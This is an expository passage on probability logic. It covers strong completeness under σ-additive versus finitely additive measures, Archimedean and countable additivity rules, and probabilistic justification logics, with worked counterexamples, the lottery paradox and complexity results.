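The countable additivity rule makes it harder to prove that every consistent set has a maximal consistent extension. For the plain Archimedean rule, adding the negation of one premise was enough whenever Lindenbaum's method rejected a possible conclusion. With the countable additivity rule, a rejected formula P≥r φ could be a conclusion of the rule for any set Φ that proves φ. Even in a countable language, a single φ can follow from uncountably many such sets. Lindenbaum's method has only countably many stages and adds finitely many formulas at each, so it cannot deal with these sets one by one.

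Completeness proofs use the maximal consistent sets as the worlds of the canonical model and also to show that its measures are σ-additive. Suppose that the events [ψ₀] ⊇ [ψ₁] ⊇ [ψ₂] ⊇ … all have measure at least t > 0 at some world u. By the countable additivity rule, the formulas ψₙ are jointly consistent, since otherwise u would contain P≥t of a contradiction. If every consistent set has a maximal consistent extension, some world contains all the ψₙ, so the intersection of the events is not empty. So if decreasing events have an empty intersection, their measures tend to 0, which for a finitely additive measure is equivalent to σ-additivity.

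Goldblatt solves this by treating Lindenbaum's lemma, which says that every consistent set has a maximal consistent extension, as an axiom about proof systems. Any strongly complete system must satisfy the lemma, because a consistent set in such a system is true at some world of some model, and the formulas true at that world form a maximal consistent set. Goldblatt proves that the consequence relation is the smallest deduction system that obeys the rules and satisfies the lemma, both for type spaces and for a wide class of other structures in which states lead to further states or to probability distributions over them. This result does not show that the rules alone generate the consequence relation.

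Lindenbaum's lemma can fail in an uncountable language, even for a system that obeys all the rules. Goldblatt considers structures in which every state assigns a natural number to each real number, and a language with a formula "x has the value n" for every real x and natural n. The set of all formulas "if x has the value n, then y does not", for different reals x and y, has no model, because there are more real numbers than natural numbers. But every countable subset has a model, because it mentions only countably many reals, which can all have different values. A sound system whose proofs use only countably many premises therefore cannot refute the set. Goldblatt shows that the set is consistent in some system that obeys all the rules, so the lemma fails for that system.

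*Continuous Markovian Logics* (Mardare, Cardelli and Larsen, 2012) also postulates the lemma. Its operators express rates instead of probabilities, for systems that wait a random time before each move. The paper cites Goldblatt for the view that the assumption is unavoidable. Goldblatt's example supports this for languages with uncountably many formulas, but for countable probabilistic languages the lemma can be proved.

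### An Archimedean rule under other operators

Kozen and colleagues replace the countable additivity rule by a stronger Archimedean rule, which also applies inside any string of probability operators:

From P≥r₁ … P≥rₖ P≥r ψ for every r < s, infer P≥r₁ … P≥rₖ P≥s ψ.

If the string is empty, this is essentially the plain Archimedean rule. With one operator in the string, the rule can be applied to the possibly counterfeit coin. Suppose that, for every r < 0.6, the probability is at least 0.8 that tails has probability at least r. Then the probability is at least 0.8 that tails has probability at least 0.6.

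The new rule follows from the countable additivity rule. The formulas P≥r ψ with r < s prove P≥s ψ, and any finite conjunction of them is equivalent to the one with the largest threshold. The countable additivity rule therefore lets us put any operator P≥r₁ in front of the premises and the conclusion, and we can repeat this for longer strings. In terms of the laws for type spaces, the new rule applies the law for events only to sequences of events that arise from increasing thresholds.

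The rule fails in the finitely additive model of Σ, where p has probability 1/2ⁿ at each world n ≥ 1 and probability 0 at world 0. The formula P≥1−1/2ⁱ ¬p is true at world 0 and at all worlds from i onwards, so it has probability 1 at world 0. But P≥1 ¬p is true only at world 0 and has probability 0 there. So at world 0, all the premises for the string P≥1 and the threshold s = 1 are true, but the conclusion P≥1 P≥1 ¬p is false.

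The rule also refutes Σ directly. Let Xᵢ mean that, with probability at least 1/4, p has probability at most 1/2ⁱ. Let Yᵢ mean that, with probability at least 1/4, p has probability at least 1 − 1/2ⁱ.

1. Σ proves Xᵢ ∨ Yᵢ for every i. Since ¬Cᵢ has probability at least 1/2, one of the two ways in which it can be true must have probability at least 1/4.
2. Suppose that Xᵢ is false for some i. Then Xₘ is false for every m ≥ i, because Xₘ implies Xᵢ, and so Yₘ is true for every m ≥ i. The rule yields P≥1/4 P≥1 p, which contradicts P≤0 E.
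3. Hence Xᵢ is true for every i. The rule yields P≥1/4 P≤0 p, which again contradicts P≤0 E.

The formula ψ, the thresholds in the string and the number s determine an instance of the rule. There are only countably many such combinations, so the Rasiowa–Sikorski lemma applies. Helena Rasiowa and Roman Sikorski used this result about Boolean algebras in a 1950 proof of Gödel's completeness theorem. Its proof relies on the Baire category theorem from topology, but for a countable language we can also construct the maximal set step by step:

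- List all instances of the rule, and start from a consistent set Φ.
- At each instance, check whether the negation of some premise is consistent with Φ and the formulas added so far. If so, add that negation.
- If not, Φ and the added formulas prove every premise. They then also prove the conclusion, so add the conclusion.
- After all instances, extend the result to a maximal set whose finite subsets are all consistent with Φ.

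For each instance of the rule, the final set contains either the conclusion or the negation of a premise. The set is therefore closed under the rule and consistent, even though proofs can be infinitely long.

### Why the countable family is enough

The canonical measures must still be σ-additive, and the earlier argument for this used the full countable additivity rule. Kozen and colleagues give a different argument, which again uses the compact space of maximal sets whose finite subsets are consistent. Each point that is not a world contains all the premises of some instance of the new rule and the negation of its conclusion. If the set of these points had positive measure, decreasing events with no common world could have measures that do not tend to 0. They prove that this set has measure zero.

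1. Let u be a world and ε a positive number. For the j-th instance, with threshold s, let Vⱼ be the event that the premise for a certain r < s is true and the conclusion false. Whatever r we choose, every point that violates the j-th instance lies in Vⱼ.
2. At u, the probability of the conclusion is the limit of the probabilities of the premises as r approaches s. This is the rule itself with one more operator P≥t in front. We can therefore choose r so close to s that Vⱼ has probability at most ε/2ʲ at u.
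3. Suppose that the events [ψ₀] ⊇ [ψ₁] ⊇ [ψ₂] ⊇ … have no world in common. Any point that they have in common must then violate some instance, and so lies in some Vⱼ.
4. By compactness, some [ψₙ] lies inside the union of finitely many of the Vⱼ. Its probability at u is therefore at most ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … = ε.

The rule allows strings of any length because of step 2. If it covered only strings of up to k operators, controlling the violations at u would require an instance with k + 1 operators.

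The resulting system is strongly complete for σ-additive models. Its canonical model has at most 2^ℵ₀ worlds, so the upper bound on the Löwenheim–Skolem number also holds for nested formulas. Kozen and colleagues prove the same completeness result for the logic of rates and for processes that may stop, whose next-move probabilities can add up to less than 1. Rates have no upper limit, so their logic needs another infinitary rule to exclude infinite rates. This rule allows a contradiction to be derived if a formula has rate at least r for every rational r. It too applies inside strings of operators.

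### Languages with infinite conjunctions

A different approach expresses the limits in the formulas. *An Infinitary Probability Logic for Type Spaces* (Meier, 2012) uses infinitely long formulas and infinitary rules to axiomatize type spaces with several players. Meier presents the result as the first strong completeness theorem for a logic with σ-additive probabilities.

Baratella (2022), in *An infinitary propositional probability logic*, simplifies the proof for a single agent whose beliefs about their own beliefs need not be certain. In Baratella's language, σ-additivity is an axiom instead of a rule. For every sequence φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, … and every whole number n ≥ 1, the axiom states that some k satisfies

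P≤1/n (φ₀∧…∧φₖ ∧ ¬(φ₀∧φ₁∧φ₂∧…)).

The events where φ₀ to φₖ are true but some later φₘ is false decrease as k grows, and their intersection is empty. The axiom expresses that their probabilities tend to 0.

It refutes Σ in one application. Take the sequence ¬C₁, ¬C₂, ¬C₃, … and n = 3. For some k, the probability that ¬C₁∧…∧¬Cₖ is true and some later ¬Cᵢ is false is at most 1/3. But ¬C₁∧…∧¬Cₖ has probability at least 1/2, so the infinite conjunction of all the ¬Cᵢ has probability at least 1/6. This conjunction implies E, which contradicts P≤0 E. In such a language we can join the members of Σ into one formula, which has a finitely additive model but no σ-additive one. The agreement between the two semantics on single formulas therefore depends on formulas being finite.

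Baratella's completeness proof defines worlds directly rather than by extending sets of formulas step by step. A world is a consistent choice, for each atomic proposition and each formula P≥r φ, between the formula and its negation. The language allows all the choices in a world to be joined into one conjunction, and the disjunction of these conjunctions over all worlds is provable. Every formula is then provably equivalent to the disjunction of the conjunctions for the worlds where it is true.

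This requires very long formulas. Conjunctions inside a probability operator must be countable, because an uncountable one might define an event that isn't measurable. Conjunctions outside the operator can have as many members as there are sets of real numbers. Baratella's bound on the number of worlds in the canonical model is equally large. Meier's bound, for countably many players, is the number of real numbers.

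Ikodinović and colleagues allow infinite conjunctions but keep the number of formulas countable. Their strong completeness theorem for countable fragments holds with or without nested operators. They also prove that Goldblatt's countable additivity rule is equivalent to their adaptation of Douglas Hoover's continuity rule for σ-additive measures. Hoover studied logics with probability quantifiers in the 1970s.

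Their result that a complete system for all σ-additive models needs such a rule does not conflict with the system of Kozen and colleagues, which includes neither. Because the countable additivity rule is sound, a strongly complete system must be able to derive whatever the rule derives, but it need not have the rule as a primitive. It can instead use, for example, the Archimedean rule for strings of operators.

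### Extensions since 2024

Chopoghloo and Pourmahdian (2024) study the language that combines nested probability operators with ○, "at the next moment". They give a strongly complete system for σ-additive models and, for the language with infinite conjunctions, a system that is strongly complete for each countable fragment. *Dynamic Probability Logic*, a follow-up by Chopoghloo, Heidarpoor and colleagues, gives a simpler system for single formulas, with an Archimedean rule that applies inside strings of ○ but not inside strings of probability operators. Strings of ○ do not require σ-additivity because ○ leads from each world to exactly one next world, where the plain Archimedean rule applies, whereas a probability operator can depend on infinitely many worlds at once.

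The follow-up paper also proves that the canonical model of the strongly complete system is computable, with or without ○, even though the system's proofs can be infinitely long. Roughly, this means that an algorithm can approximate the probabilities at a world to any accuracy, given enough information about which formulas the world contains.

The countable-instance method has also proved useful outside completeness proofs. In *Goldblatt-Thomason Theorem for Probability Logic*, Chopoghloo, Pourmahdian and Zoghifard (2026) ask which classes of Markov processes a set of formulas can define. A set of formulas defines a class if the formulas are valid in exactly the processes of that class. For example, the type spaces whose player is certain of their own beliefs form a definable class. Goldblatt and Thomason answered the question for ordinary modal logic by listing constructions under which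 a definable class must be closed. Later proofs used ultraproducts, which do not preserve all probability formulas. Chopoghloo, Pourmahdian and Zoghifard therefore replace ultraproducts with a construction on maximal sets adapted from Kozen and coauthors, and restrict this construction to processes whose σ-algebra has a countable generating algebra.

One of their lemmas relies on σ-additivity for a simple construction. Suppose that, at a world w, each formula of a set Γ is true, has probability 1, has probability 1 of having probability 1, and so on. Then we can obtain a smaller model that contains w and makes Γ true everywhere by keeping only the worlds where all these iterated formulas are true. These worlds form an intersection of countably many events, each of probability 1 at every world we keep, so by σ-additivity the intersection also has probability 1 there.

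The lemma fails under finite additivity. For every n ≥ 1, take a pair of worlds, one where the coin lands tails and one where it lands heads. Let both worlds assign probability 1/2ⁿ to the tails world of their pair and the rest to the heads world. Add a world o whose measure is a fair infinite lottery over the heads worlds. Let Γ be the set of formulas "tails has probability at most 1/2ⁱ", for all i. Each formula is true at o and at all but finitely many pairs, and the worlds of a pair assign positive probability only to that pair. So at o each formula has probability 1, has probability 1 of having probability 1, and so on. But o is the only world where all of Γ is true, and o assigns itself probability 0.

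## How is a reason for a belief given a probability?

So far, we have assigned probabilities to sentences about facts, such as a coin landing tails. People are also unsure about their reasons for believing such facts. In an example from Kokkinis and colleagues, Anna's friend Bethany phones to tell her that tax rates will increase. Anna then reads the same claim in the New York Times, which she trusts much more than Bethany. She has two reasons for one belief, and they should have different probabilities, say 0.3 for the phone call and 0.8 for the newspaper. To express this, we need a base logic with formulas about reasons.

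### Justification logic

Justification logic has formulas of the form t:α, which mean that t justifies α, or that the agent believes α for reason t. In modal logics of belief, □α means that the agent believes α, but the formula doesn't include the reason. Sergei Artemov developed the first justification logic, the Logic of Proofs, in which terms such as t stood for formal proofs in arithmetic. In later work, terms can stand for any kind of evidence, such as an observation or a newspaper report.

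The simplest terms are constants and variables. If s and t are terms, so are s·t, s+t and !t. Sentences combine atomic propositions and formulas t:α by ¬ and ∧, and α may itself contain terms. The basic system, J, adds two axioms and a rule to classical propositional logic:

- **Application:** s:(α→β) → (t:α → (s·t):β). A reason for an implication and a reason for its antecedent combine into a reason for its consequent.
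- **Sum:** (s:α ∨ t:α) → (s+t):α. A reason remains a reason when we add further evidence to it.
- **Axiom necessitation:** if c is a constant and α is an axiom, then c:α is a theorem, and so are !c:c:α, !!c:!c:c:α and so on.

The last rule gives the agent reasons for the laws of logic. Kokkinis compares c to a student's proof and !c to a tutor's check that the proof is correct. A constant specification lists which constants justify which axioms. Unless we state otherwise, every constant justifies every axiom.

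Suppose, for example, that x is a reason for α or y is a reason for β, and we want one term that justifies α∨β in either case. Let the constant a justify α→(α∨β) and the constant b justify β→(α∨β). By application, a·x justifies α∨β if x justifies α, and b·y justifies α∨β if y justifies β. By the sum axiom, a·x + b·y justifies α∨β in either case.

J has a property called internalization. If α follows from β₁, …, βₙ in J, then for any terms t₁, …, tₙ there is a term t such that t:α follows from t₁:β₁, …, tₙ:βₙ. The term t encodes the steps of the proof. Internalization requires that each axiom have a constant that justifies it.

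J does not contain the principle t:α → α, so α can be false even when t is a reason for it. The Logic of Proofs contains the principle because a correct proof in arithmetic establishes its conclusion.

### Models of justification logic

Alexey Mkrtychev introduced simple models for the Logic of Proofs, and Roman Kuznets adapted them to J. A model consists of a truth assignment for the atomic propositions and an evidence function E. For each term t, E(t) is the set of formulas that t justifies, and t:α is true exactly when α belongs to E(t). The evidence function must satisfy three conditions, one for each principle above:

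- If α→β is in E(s) and α is in E(t), then β is in E(s·t).
- Every formula in E(s) or E(t) is in E(s+t).
- E(c) contains the axioms that c justifies, E(!c) contains the formulas c:α for these axioms, and so on.

A formula is a theorem of J exactly when it is true in all these models. Whether t:α is true does not depend on whether α is true. Logically equivalent sentences can have different reasons. For instance, a variable x can justify p without justifying ¬¬p, because no condition requires E(x) to contain ¬¬p. But some term built from x and constants does justify ¬¬p.

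### Two reasons for one claim

PJ, the non-iterated probabilistic logic over J, is the case of PL in which each world has a model of J, so P≥s(t:α) is true if the worlds where t justifies α have measure at least s. Its axioms and rules are those of LPP₂, with necessitation for the theorems of J. A measurable model must have an event [t:α] for every term t and sentence α, as well as events for the atomic propositions.

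Let α be the statement "tax rates will increase", let b be Bethany's call, and let n be the newspaper report. Anna's opinion is P=0.3(b:α) ∧ P=0.8(n:α). One model of this formula has four worlds, with probabilities chosen so that the two reasons are independent.

| World | b justifies α | n justifies α | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| both reasons | yes | yes | 0.24 |
| only the call | yes | no | 0.06 |
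| only the newspaper | no | yes | 0.56 |
| neither | no | no | 0.14 |

By the sum axiom, b+n justifies α at the first three worlds, so (b+n):α has probability at least 0.86. PJ guarantees only 0.8. If Bethany is repeating what she read in the newspaper, b might justify α only at worlds where n does too, and the call then adds no support for α.

The table does not specify at which worlds α is true, and PJ does not constrain this. Anna's opinion has a model where tax rates increase at no world, so α has probability 0. The number 0.8 is the probability that the newspaper report gives Anna a reason for the belief, which need not be the probability of the belief itself. To connect the two, we can add the assumption P≥1(n:α → α), which means that, with probability 1, α is true if the newspaper justifies it. Then α has probability at least 0.8.

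Kokkinis explains why PJ attaches the probability to n:α instead of using the simpler formula n → P≥0.8 α, which treats the report as a proposition n. The simpler formula gives α a probability of at least 0.8 only if n is true, and people can believe something for a false reason. It also cannot keep the two sources separate. If n and b were both true, then n → P=0.8 α and b → P=0.3 α would require α to have two different probabilities.

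### Combining uncertain reasons

The application axiom combines two reasons into one. If the reasons are uncertain, we might expect their probabilities to multiply:

P≥s(v:α) ∧ P≥r(u:(α→β)) → P≥r·s((u·v):β).

In *First Steps towards Probabilistic Justification Logic*, Kokkinis and colleagues prove this formula for models in which the events [u:(α→β)] and [v:α] are independent. By the application axiom, (u·v):β is true wherever u:(α→β) and v:α are both true, so the event [(u·v):β] contains the intersection of the other two. By independence, the probability of this intersection is the product of their probabilities, which is at least r·s.

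Without independence, the formula can fail. Suppose Anna tosses a fair coin to decide which of two meetings to attend. At the first she would learn that if the budget fails, taxes will rise (p→q). At the second she would learn that the budget fails (p). Let the variables x and y stand for what she hears at the first and second meetings, respectively. The model has one world for each outcome of the toss, and every term justifies only what the conditions on evidence functions require.

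| World | E(x) | E(y) | E(x·y) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first meeting | p→q | empty | empty | 0.5 |
| second meeting | empty | p | empty | 0.5 |

Anna is sure to learn exactly one of the two facts, so x and y never both contribute something at the same world. A formula enters E(x·y) at a world only when they both do, so E(x·y) is empty at both worlds. As a result, (x·y):q has probability 0, not the 0.25 that the formula requires, even though x:(p→q) and y:p each have probability 0.5.

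In every model, the combined reason has probability at least r+s−1, as for modus ponens with uncertain premises. When r = s = 0.7, this weaker bound is 0.4, whereas independence would give 0.49. No better general bound exists, since we can choose a model where the two reasons overlap as little as possible and the evidence functions are as small as possible.

The difference between r·s and r+s−1 is (1−r)·(1−s), which is 0 if one of the reasons is certain. So PJ has a version of internalization that doesn't need independence. If α follows from β₁, …, βₙ in J, and one of the formulas tᵢ:βᵢ has probability at least s while the others are certain, then some term justifies α with probability at least s. The same holds if the conjunction of the formulas tᵢ:βᵢ has probability at least s.

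The product formula also holds when the reasons tend to occur together, because their intersection is then more probable than under independence. It can fail only when the reasons tend to exclude each other, like the two meetings.

### Can PJ express independence?

Kokkinis (2016), in *Uncertain Reasoning in Justification Logic*, remarks that a syntactic characterization of independence seems impossible in PJ. This is true of single formulas, for much the same reason that no formula built from P≥s expresses "p is at least as probable as q". Suppose two independent events both have probability 1/π in a model with one world for each combination of them. The events stop being independent if we move some weight from the world with both events to the world with only the first, and an equal weight from the world with neither to the world with only the second. But any given formula keeps its truth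 value if the weight is small enough.

An infinite set of formulas does express independence. For sentences γ and δ, it contains these two formulas for all rational numbers r and s from 0 to 1:

- P≥r γ ∧ P≥s δ → P≥r·s(γ∧δ)
- P≤r γ ∧ P≤s δ → P≤r·s(γ∧δ)

Suppose γ has probability a and δ has probability b. The first group of formulas, with rational r and s approaching a and b from below, implies that γ∧δ has probability at least a·b. The second group, with r and s approaching from above, implies that this probability is at most a·b. Anyone who considers two sources independent can therefore add these formulas as premises. For fixed r and s, the first formula alone, with u:(α→β) for γ and v:α for δ, is enough to derive the product formula.

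### Milnikel's logic of uncertain justifications

Robert Milnikel made independence part of the logic itself. In *The Logic of Uncertain Justifications* (2014), the formula t:_q α means that t justifies α with degree at least q, and so corresponds to P≥q(t:α). Besides the tautologies, there are three kinds of axiom:

- **Application:** s:_p (α→β) → (t:_q α → (s·t):_{p·q} β).
- **Sum:** s:_r α → (s+t):_r α, and likewise for t.
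- **Weakening:** s:_p α → s:_q α, if p ≥ q.

Kokkinis and colleagues show that the translations of the sum and weakening axioms are theorems of PJ. The translation of the application axiom is the product formula, so it holds for independent reasons but not in general. In the example of the two meetings, Milnikel's axiom would give Anna a reason of degree 0.25 for believing that taxes will rise, although she never has both premises. The sum axiom does not use independence, so degrees 0.3 and 0.8 yield only 0.8 for the combined evidence, whereas independent probabilities would give 0.86.

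Milnikel's models have worlds linked by an accessibility relation but no probability measures. They assign an interval of degrees, either [0,r) or [0,r] for a rational number r, to each combination of world, term and formula. The formula t:_q α is true at a world if q lies in the interval for that world, t and α, and α is true at all accessible worlds.

Because of these intervals, Milnikel's system needs no rule with infinitely many premises. If the interval is [0,0.8), t justifies α with every degree below 0.8 but not with degree 0.8. The Archimedean rule excludes this in PJ, so Milnikel's degrees behave differently from probabilities.

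### Other approaches to uncertain reasons

Other logicians have modelled uncertain reasons without probability spaces. Meghdad Ghari replaces the classical base with fuzzy logics, in which sentences can be partly true, and proves that Milnikel's principles still hold. Tuan-Fang Fan and Churn-Jung Liau use possibility theory, which doesn't add degrees of certainty the way probability theory adds probabilities. In their logic, if s justifies α with certainty r and t justifies α with certainty q, then s justifies α with the larger of the two certainties. Bethany's call would then be as good a reason as the newspaper report. In *Probabilistic Justification Logic*, Kokkinis and colleagues object to this principle because they want their own logic to allow different degrees of belief for different kinds of evidence for a claim.

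A more radical change gives probabilities to the reasons themselves. Lehmann and Studer (2019), in *Subset models for justification logic*, interpret a term t as a set of worlds, and t:α is true if α is true at every world in that set. If the set has a measure, the reason t has a probability, whatever it justifies. Unlike in PJ, a claim must be at least as probable as any reason that justifies it, because [α] contains the set for the reason. If Anna's two reasons both justify α, are independent and have probabilities 0.3 and 0.8, then α has probability at least 0.86. Lehmann and Studer show that their models cover an earlier method by Artemov for aggregating probabilistic evidence.

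Zoran Ognjanović, Nenad Savić and Thomas Studer instead add operators for approximate conditional probabilities, which can express rules with exceptions. For example, a reason for "Tweety is a bird" usually yields a reason for "Tweety flies". They express this with a formula in which the probability of the second reason given the first is approximately 1.

### Reasons for probability statements

PJ cannot express that someone has a reason for believing a probability statement. Suppose a coin looks like a counterfeit that Anna has seen before. Her evidence t supports the claim that the coin favours tails, P≥0.6 p, but she is not sure how good the evidence is. Her opinion is

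P≥0.8(t:P≥0.6 p).

This is a formula of PPJ, the iterated logic over J. Its grammar is

A ::= p | t:A | ¬A | A ∧ A | P≥s A.

Terms can apply to probability formulas, and probability operators can apply to formulas that contain terms. Each world has its own evidence function and, as in the iterated logic over classical logic, its own probability space. The constants also justify the axioms about probability, so a term can encode an argument about probabilities.

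The formula t:P≥0.6 p can be true at a world where P≥0.6 p is false. Even t:(P≥0.7 p ∧ P≥0.4 ¬p) has a model, although no probability measure satisfies P≥0.7 p ∧ P≥0.4 ¬p. For satisfiability, formulas inside the scope of a term behave almost like atomic propositions and matter only through the conditions on the evidence function.

### The lottery paradox

With probabilities inside reasons, PPJ can represent a puzzle that Henry Kyburg raised in 1961. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Suppose it is rational to believe a proposition exactly when its probability is above 0.99. Each ticket loses with probability 0.999, so it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose. If rational belief is closed under conjunction, it is rational to believe that all the tickets will lose, even though it is also rational to believe that one of them will win.

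Kokkinis and colleagues reconstruct the argument in *Probabilistic Justification Logic*. Let wᵢ mean that ticket i wins.

1. A term tᵢ justifies P=0.999 ¬wᵢ. With the help of constants, it gives us a reason for P>0.99 ¬wᵢ, which we also call tᵢ.
2. We add a principle that turns high probability into belief. For each term t there is a term pb(t) such that t:(P>0.99 A) → pb(t):A. Hence pb(tᵢ) justifies ¬wᵢ.
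3. Let the constant c justify A→(B→(A∧B)). If s₁ justifies A and s₂ justifies B, then by applying the application axiom twice we see that (c·s₁)·s₂ justifies A∧B. We call this term con(s₁,s₂).
4. By using step 3 repeatedly, we can combine all the terms pb(tᵢ) into a single reason for ¬w₁∧…∧¬w₁₀₀₀.

The believer also has a reason for w₁∨…∨w₁₀₀₀, and therefore has a reason for a contradiction. PPJ is still consistent, since a formula t:A can be true when A is a contradiction, but no rational person should have such a belief.

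Kokkinis and colleagues propose to block step 4 by restricting the constant specification so that step 3 is valid only if con(s₁,s₂) does not contain two different subterms of the form pb(t). The idea comes from Hannes Leitgeb's theory of belief, in which we cannot conjoin beliefs formed in different contexts.

The restriction still allows some beliefs about several tickets. We can first reason about probabilities inside a term and then apply pb once. Tickets 1 and 2 both lose with probability 0.998, so we can have a reason for P>0.99(¬w₁∧¬w₂) and turn it into a belief that both will lose. This works for up to nine tickets, since nine tickets all lose with probability 0.991. Ten tickets all lose with probability exactly 0.99, which is not above the threshold. A believer can therefore believe that tickets 1 to 9 will lose and that tickets 10 to 18 will lose without believing that all eighteen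 will lose.

However, the choice of constants alone cannot enforce the restriction. A constant specification pairs constants with axioms and does not mention the terms s₁ and s₂. If c justifies A→(B→(A∧B)), the application axiom yields a reason for A∧B whatever s₁ and s₂ are. To block the paradox through constants, we would have to leave these axioms without a justification whenever A and B are about losing tickets. Someone who heard the organiser announce that ticket 1 had lost, and later that ticket 2 had lost, might then have no reason to believe that both had lost. Alternatively, we could restrict the application axiom, which would change the logic. J. Kokkinis and colleagues call their treatment of the paradox very sketchy and suggest further work on it.

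### How hard are these logics?

Satisfiability in J is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. An algorithm for it first guesses which atomic propositions and which formulas t:α in the given formula are true. It then checks that the formulas t:α it has made true don't force one it has made false to be true. For example, if x:(p→q) and y:p are true, then (x·y):q cannot be false.

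This check is in coNP because a conflict has a short certificate. We choose a false formula t:β and split t into its parts, down to constants and terms that justify something by assumption. We then assign an axiom scheme to each constant and work back up to β, matching the schemes by unification, which finds the most general common instance of two patterns. We assign schemes rather than individual axioms because a constant may justify infinitely many axioms, but J has only finitely many axiom schemes. The method therefore requires a schematic constant specification, in which a constant that justifies one instance of a scheme justifies all of them.

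The corresponding modal logic without reasons, K, has a PSPACE-complete satisfiability problem, even though J is more detailed. Replacing all the terms in a theorem of J by □ gives a theorem of K, and every theorem of K arises in this way. But to make □α false in K, we need an accessible world where α is false, and nested boxes can require a whole tree of worlds. In J, we can make t:α false just by keeping α out of E(t).

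By the small model theorem, satisfiability in PJ is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete. *The Complexity of Non-Iterated Probabilistic Justification Logic* (Kokkinis, 2018) shows that deciding whether a formula of PJ is provable is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the class of problems whose complements are in Σ₂ᵖ. The same holds for J. These results assume that each axiom has a constant that justifies it, and that the constant specification is schematic and can be checked in polynomial time.

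In PPJ, the check for conflicts is more complicated because some probability axioms have numerical conditions. For example, P≤r A → P<s A is an axiom only if r < s. The algorithm collects these conditions while it matches the schemes, then tests whether the resulting linear inequalities have a solution. The expression min(1, r+s) in lower additivity is not linear, so the algorithm guesses whether r+s exceeds 1 and treats the two cases separately. The check remains in coNP.

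In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Justification Logic*, Kokkinis then adapts the method for nested probabilities, which searches through a tree of worlds. The algorithm treats each formula t:A as atomic and runs the check at every world. Problems in coNP need only polynomial memory, so the whole search does too. The table gives the class for which each satisfiability problem is complete.

| Base logic | Without probabilities | Non-iterated | Iterated |
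|---|---|---|---|
| classical logic | NP | NP | PSPACE |
| J | Σ₂ᵖ | Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |

The base logic determines the complexity of non-iterated logics. In iterated logics, complexity depends on the nesting, and adding reasons does not change the complexity class.

### Strong completeness

PJ and PPJ are strongly complete for measurable models with finitely additive measures, no matter which constants justify which axioms. The proofs follow the method for classical logic. For PJ, the only change is that the canonical model uses models of J as its worlds instead of valuations.

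For PPJ, the worlds are the maximal consistent sets of the whole language, and each needs an evidence function as well as a measure. At a world w, we let E(t) contain A exactly when t:A belongs to w. The conditions on evidence functions then follow from the axioms of J. For instance, if s:(A→B) and t:A belong to w, then so does (s·t):B by the application axiom, and hence B is in E(s·t). The measures are built in the same way as over classical logic, so again we can conclude from the construction only that they are finitely additive.

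## Do justification logics need σ-additive measures?

The completeness proofs for PJ and PPJ both produce finitely additive measures. In 2019 Kokkinis noted that probabilistic logics over classical logic had semantics with both kinds of measure, while those over justification logic had only the finitely additive kind. Kokkinis's own models use σ-additive measures and allow J as the base logic, but the results concern single formulas. Satisfiable formulas have finite models, so the choice of measure doesn't affect these results. A completeness theorem for σ-additive models was still missing.

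No paper up to 2026 appears to axiomatize a justification logic with σ-additive measures. Lehnherr, Ognjanović and Studer (2021), in *A logic of interactive proofs*, again use finitely additive measures. They remark that treating σ-additivity properly needs countable conjunctions and disjunctions, which they prefer to leave out. The published definitions are enough to work out what σ-additivity would change. PJ has the same consequences under either semantics, but PPJ needs a stronger rule.

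### PJ: the measure can always be σ-additive

A model of J makes each atomic proposition and each formula t:α true or false, so we can treat it as a valuation of these basic formulas. A valuation is a model of J if it satisfies the conditions on evidence functions, and each condition involves only finitely many basic formulas. For example, the condition for application requires (s·t):β to be true whenever s:(α→β) and t:α are.

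Let Θ be the set of all instances of these conditions, written as formulas. The models of J are exactly the valuations that satisfy Θ. Suppose every finite subset of a set Γ of formulas is true in some model of J. Each of these models also satisfies Θ, so every finite subset of Γ ∪ Θ is satisfiable. By the compactness of propositional logic, some valuation satisfies Γ ∪ Θ, and this valuation is a model of J in which Γ is true.

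Compactness was the only special fact the extension theorem needed, so the theorem carries over to PJ. Given any finitely additive model of PJ with measure μ, the new worlds are all models of J, and the set of those where α is true gets measure μ([α]). As before, this extends to a σ-additive measure by compactness and Carathéodory's theorem, and every formula of PJ keeps its truth value.

The axiom system for PJ is therefore also strongly complete for σ-additive models. This holds for every constant specification, because the specification only affects which formulas of the form c:α, !c:c:α and so on must be true. Kokkinis and colleagues already use all models of J as the worlds of PJ's canonical model, so their proof needs only one more step, extending the measure.

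For example, suppose Anna has an infinite inbox of emails x₀, x₁, x₂, …. Exactly one of them gives her a reason to believe p, and each is equally likely to be that one. Let y stand for the whole inbox, which justifies p at every world. In the finitely additive model, each formula xₙ:p has probability 0 and y:p has probability 1. In the new σ-additive model, it is certain that the inbox justifies p and that no single email does. J allows this because no condition on evidence functions requires an email to justify p whenever the inbox does.

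Suppose we add the condition that y justifies p only if some xₙ does. Compactness then fails, because the set containing y:p and ¬(xₙ:p) for every n has no model, although each of its finite subsets has one. The set containing P≥1(y:p) and P≤0(xₙ:p) for every n would have a finitely additive model but no σ-additive one, even without nested probabilities.

### Evidence in the limit

The logic of Lehnherr and colleagues has a term that behaves like y. The logic describes protocols in which a prover answers challenges to convince a verifier that the prover knows something. The term f_t^n stands for a run of complexity n in which the prover relies on evidence t. For each fixed k and all large enough n, such a run convinces the verifier of α with probability at least 1 − 1/nᵏ if t is evidence for α, and at most 1/nᵏ if it is not.

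The logic also has a term f_t^ω for an ideal run, which justifies everything that the finite runs justify. By one axiom, the ideal run convinces the verifier with probability approximately 1 when the prover has the evidence, and by another, this probability is approximately 0 when the prover lacks it. "Approximately r" means within 1/n of r for every n.

Finite additivity is enough for the axiom about provers with evidence. The event that the ideal run convinces the verifier contains the corresponding event for each finite run, so its probability is at least 1 − 1/n for every n. The soundness proof in the paper works through only this case, and the axiom about provers without evidence does not follow from the definition of a model. For a counterexample, take a model with one world where p is true, the prover has no evidence for p, and the ideal run convinces the verifier although no finite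 run does. The conditions on finite runs hold, but the ideal run convinces the verifier with probability 1.

We could require every model to satisfy the axiom. Or we could let the ideal run justify only what some finite run justifies, and use real-valued σ-additive measures. The events for the finite runs then increase to the event for the ideal run, so that event's probability is the limit of their probabilities. For a prover without evidence, this limit is 0. Even with this restriction, finite additivity would not be enough, because a union of events of probability 0 could have probability 1, as in the inbox example.

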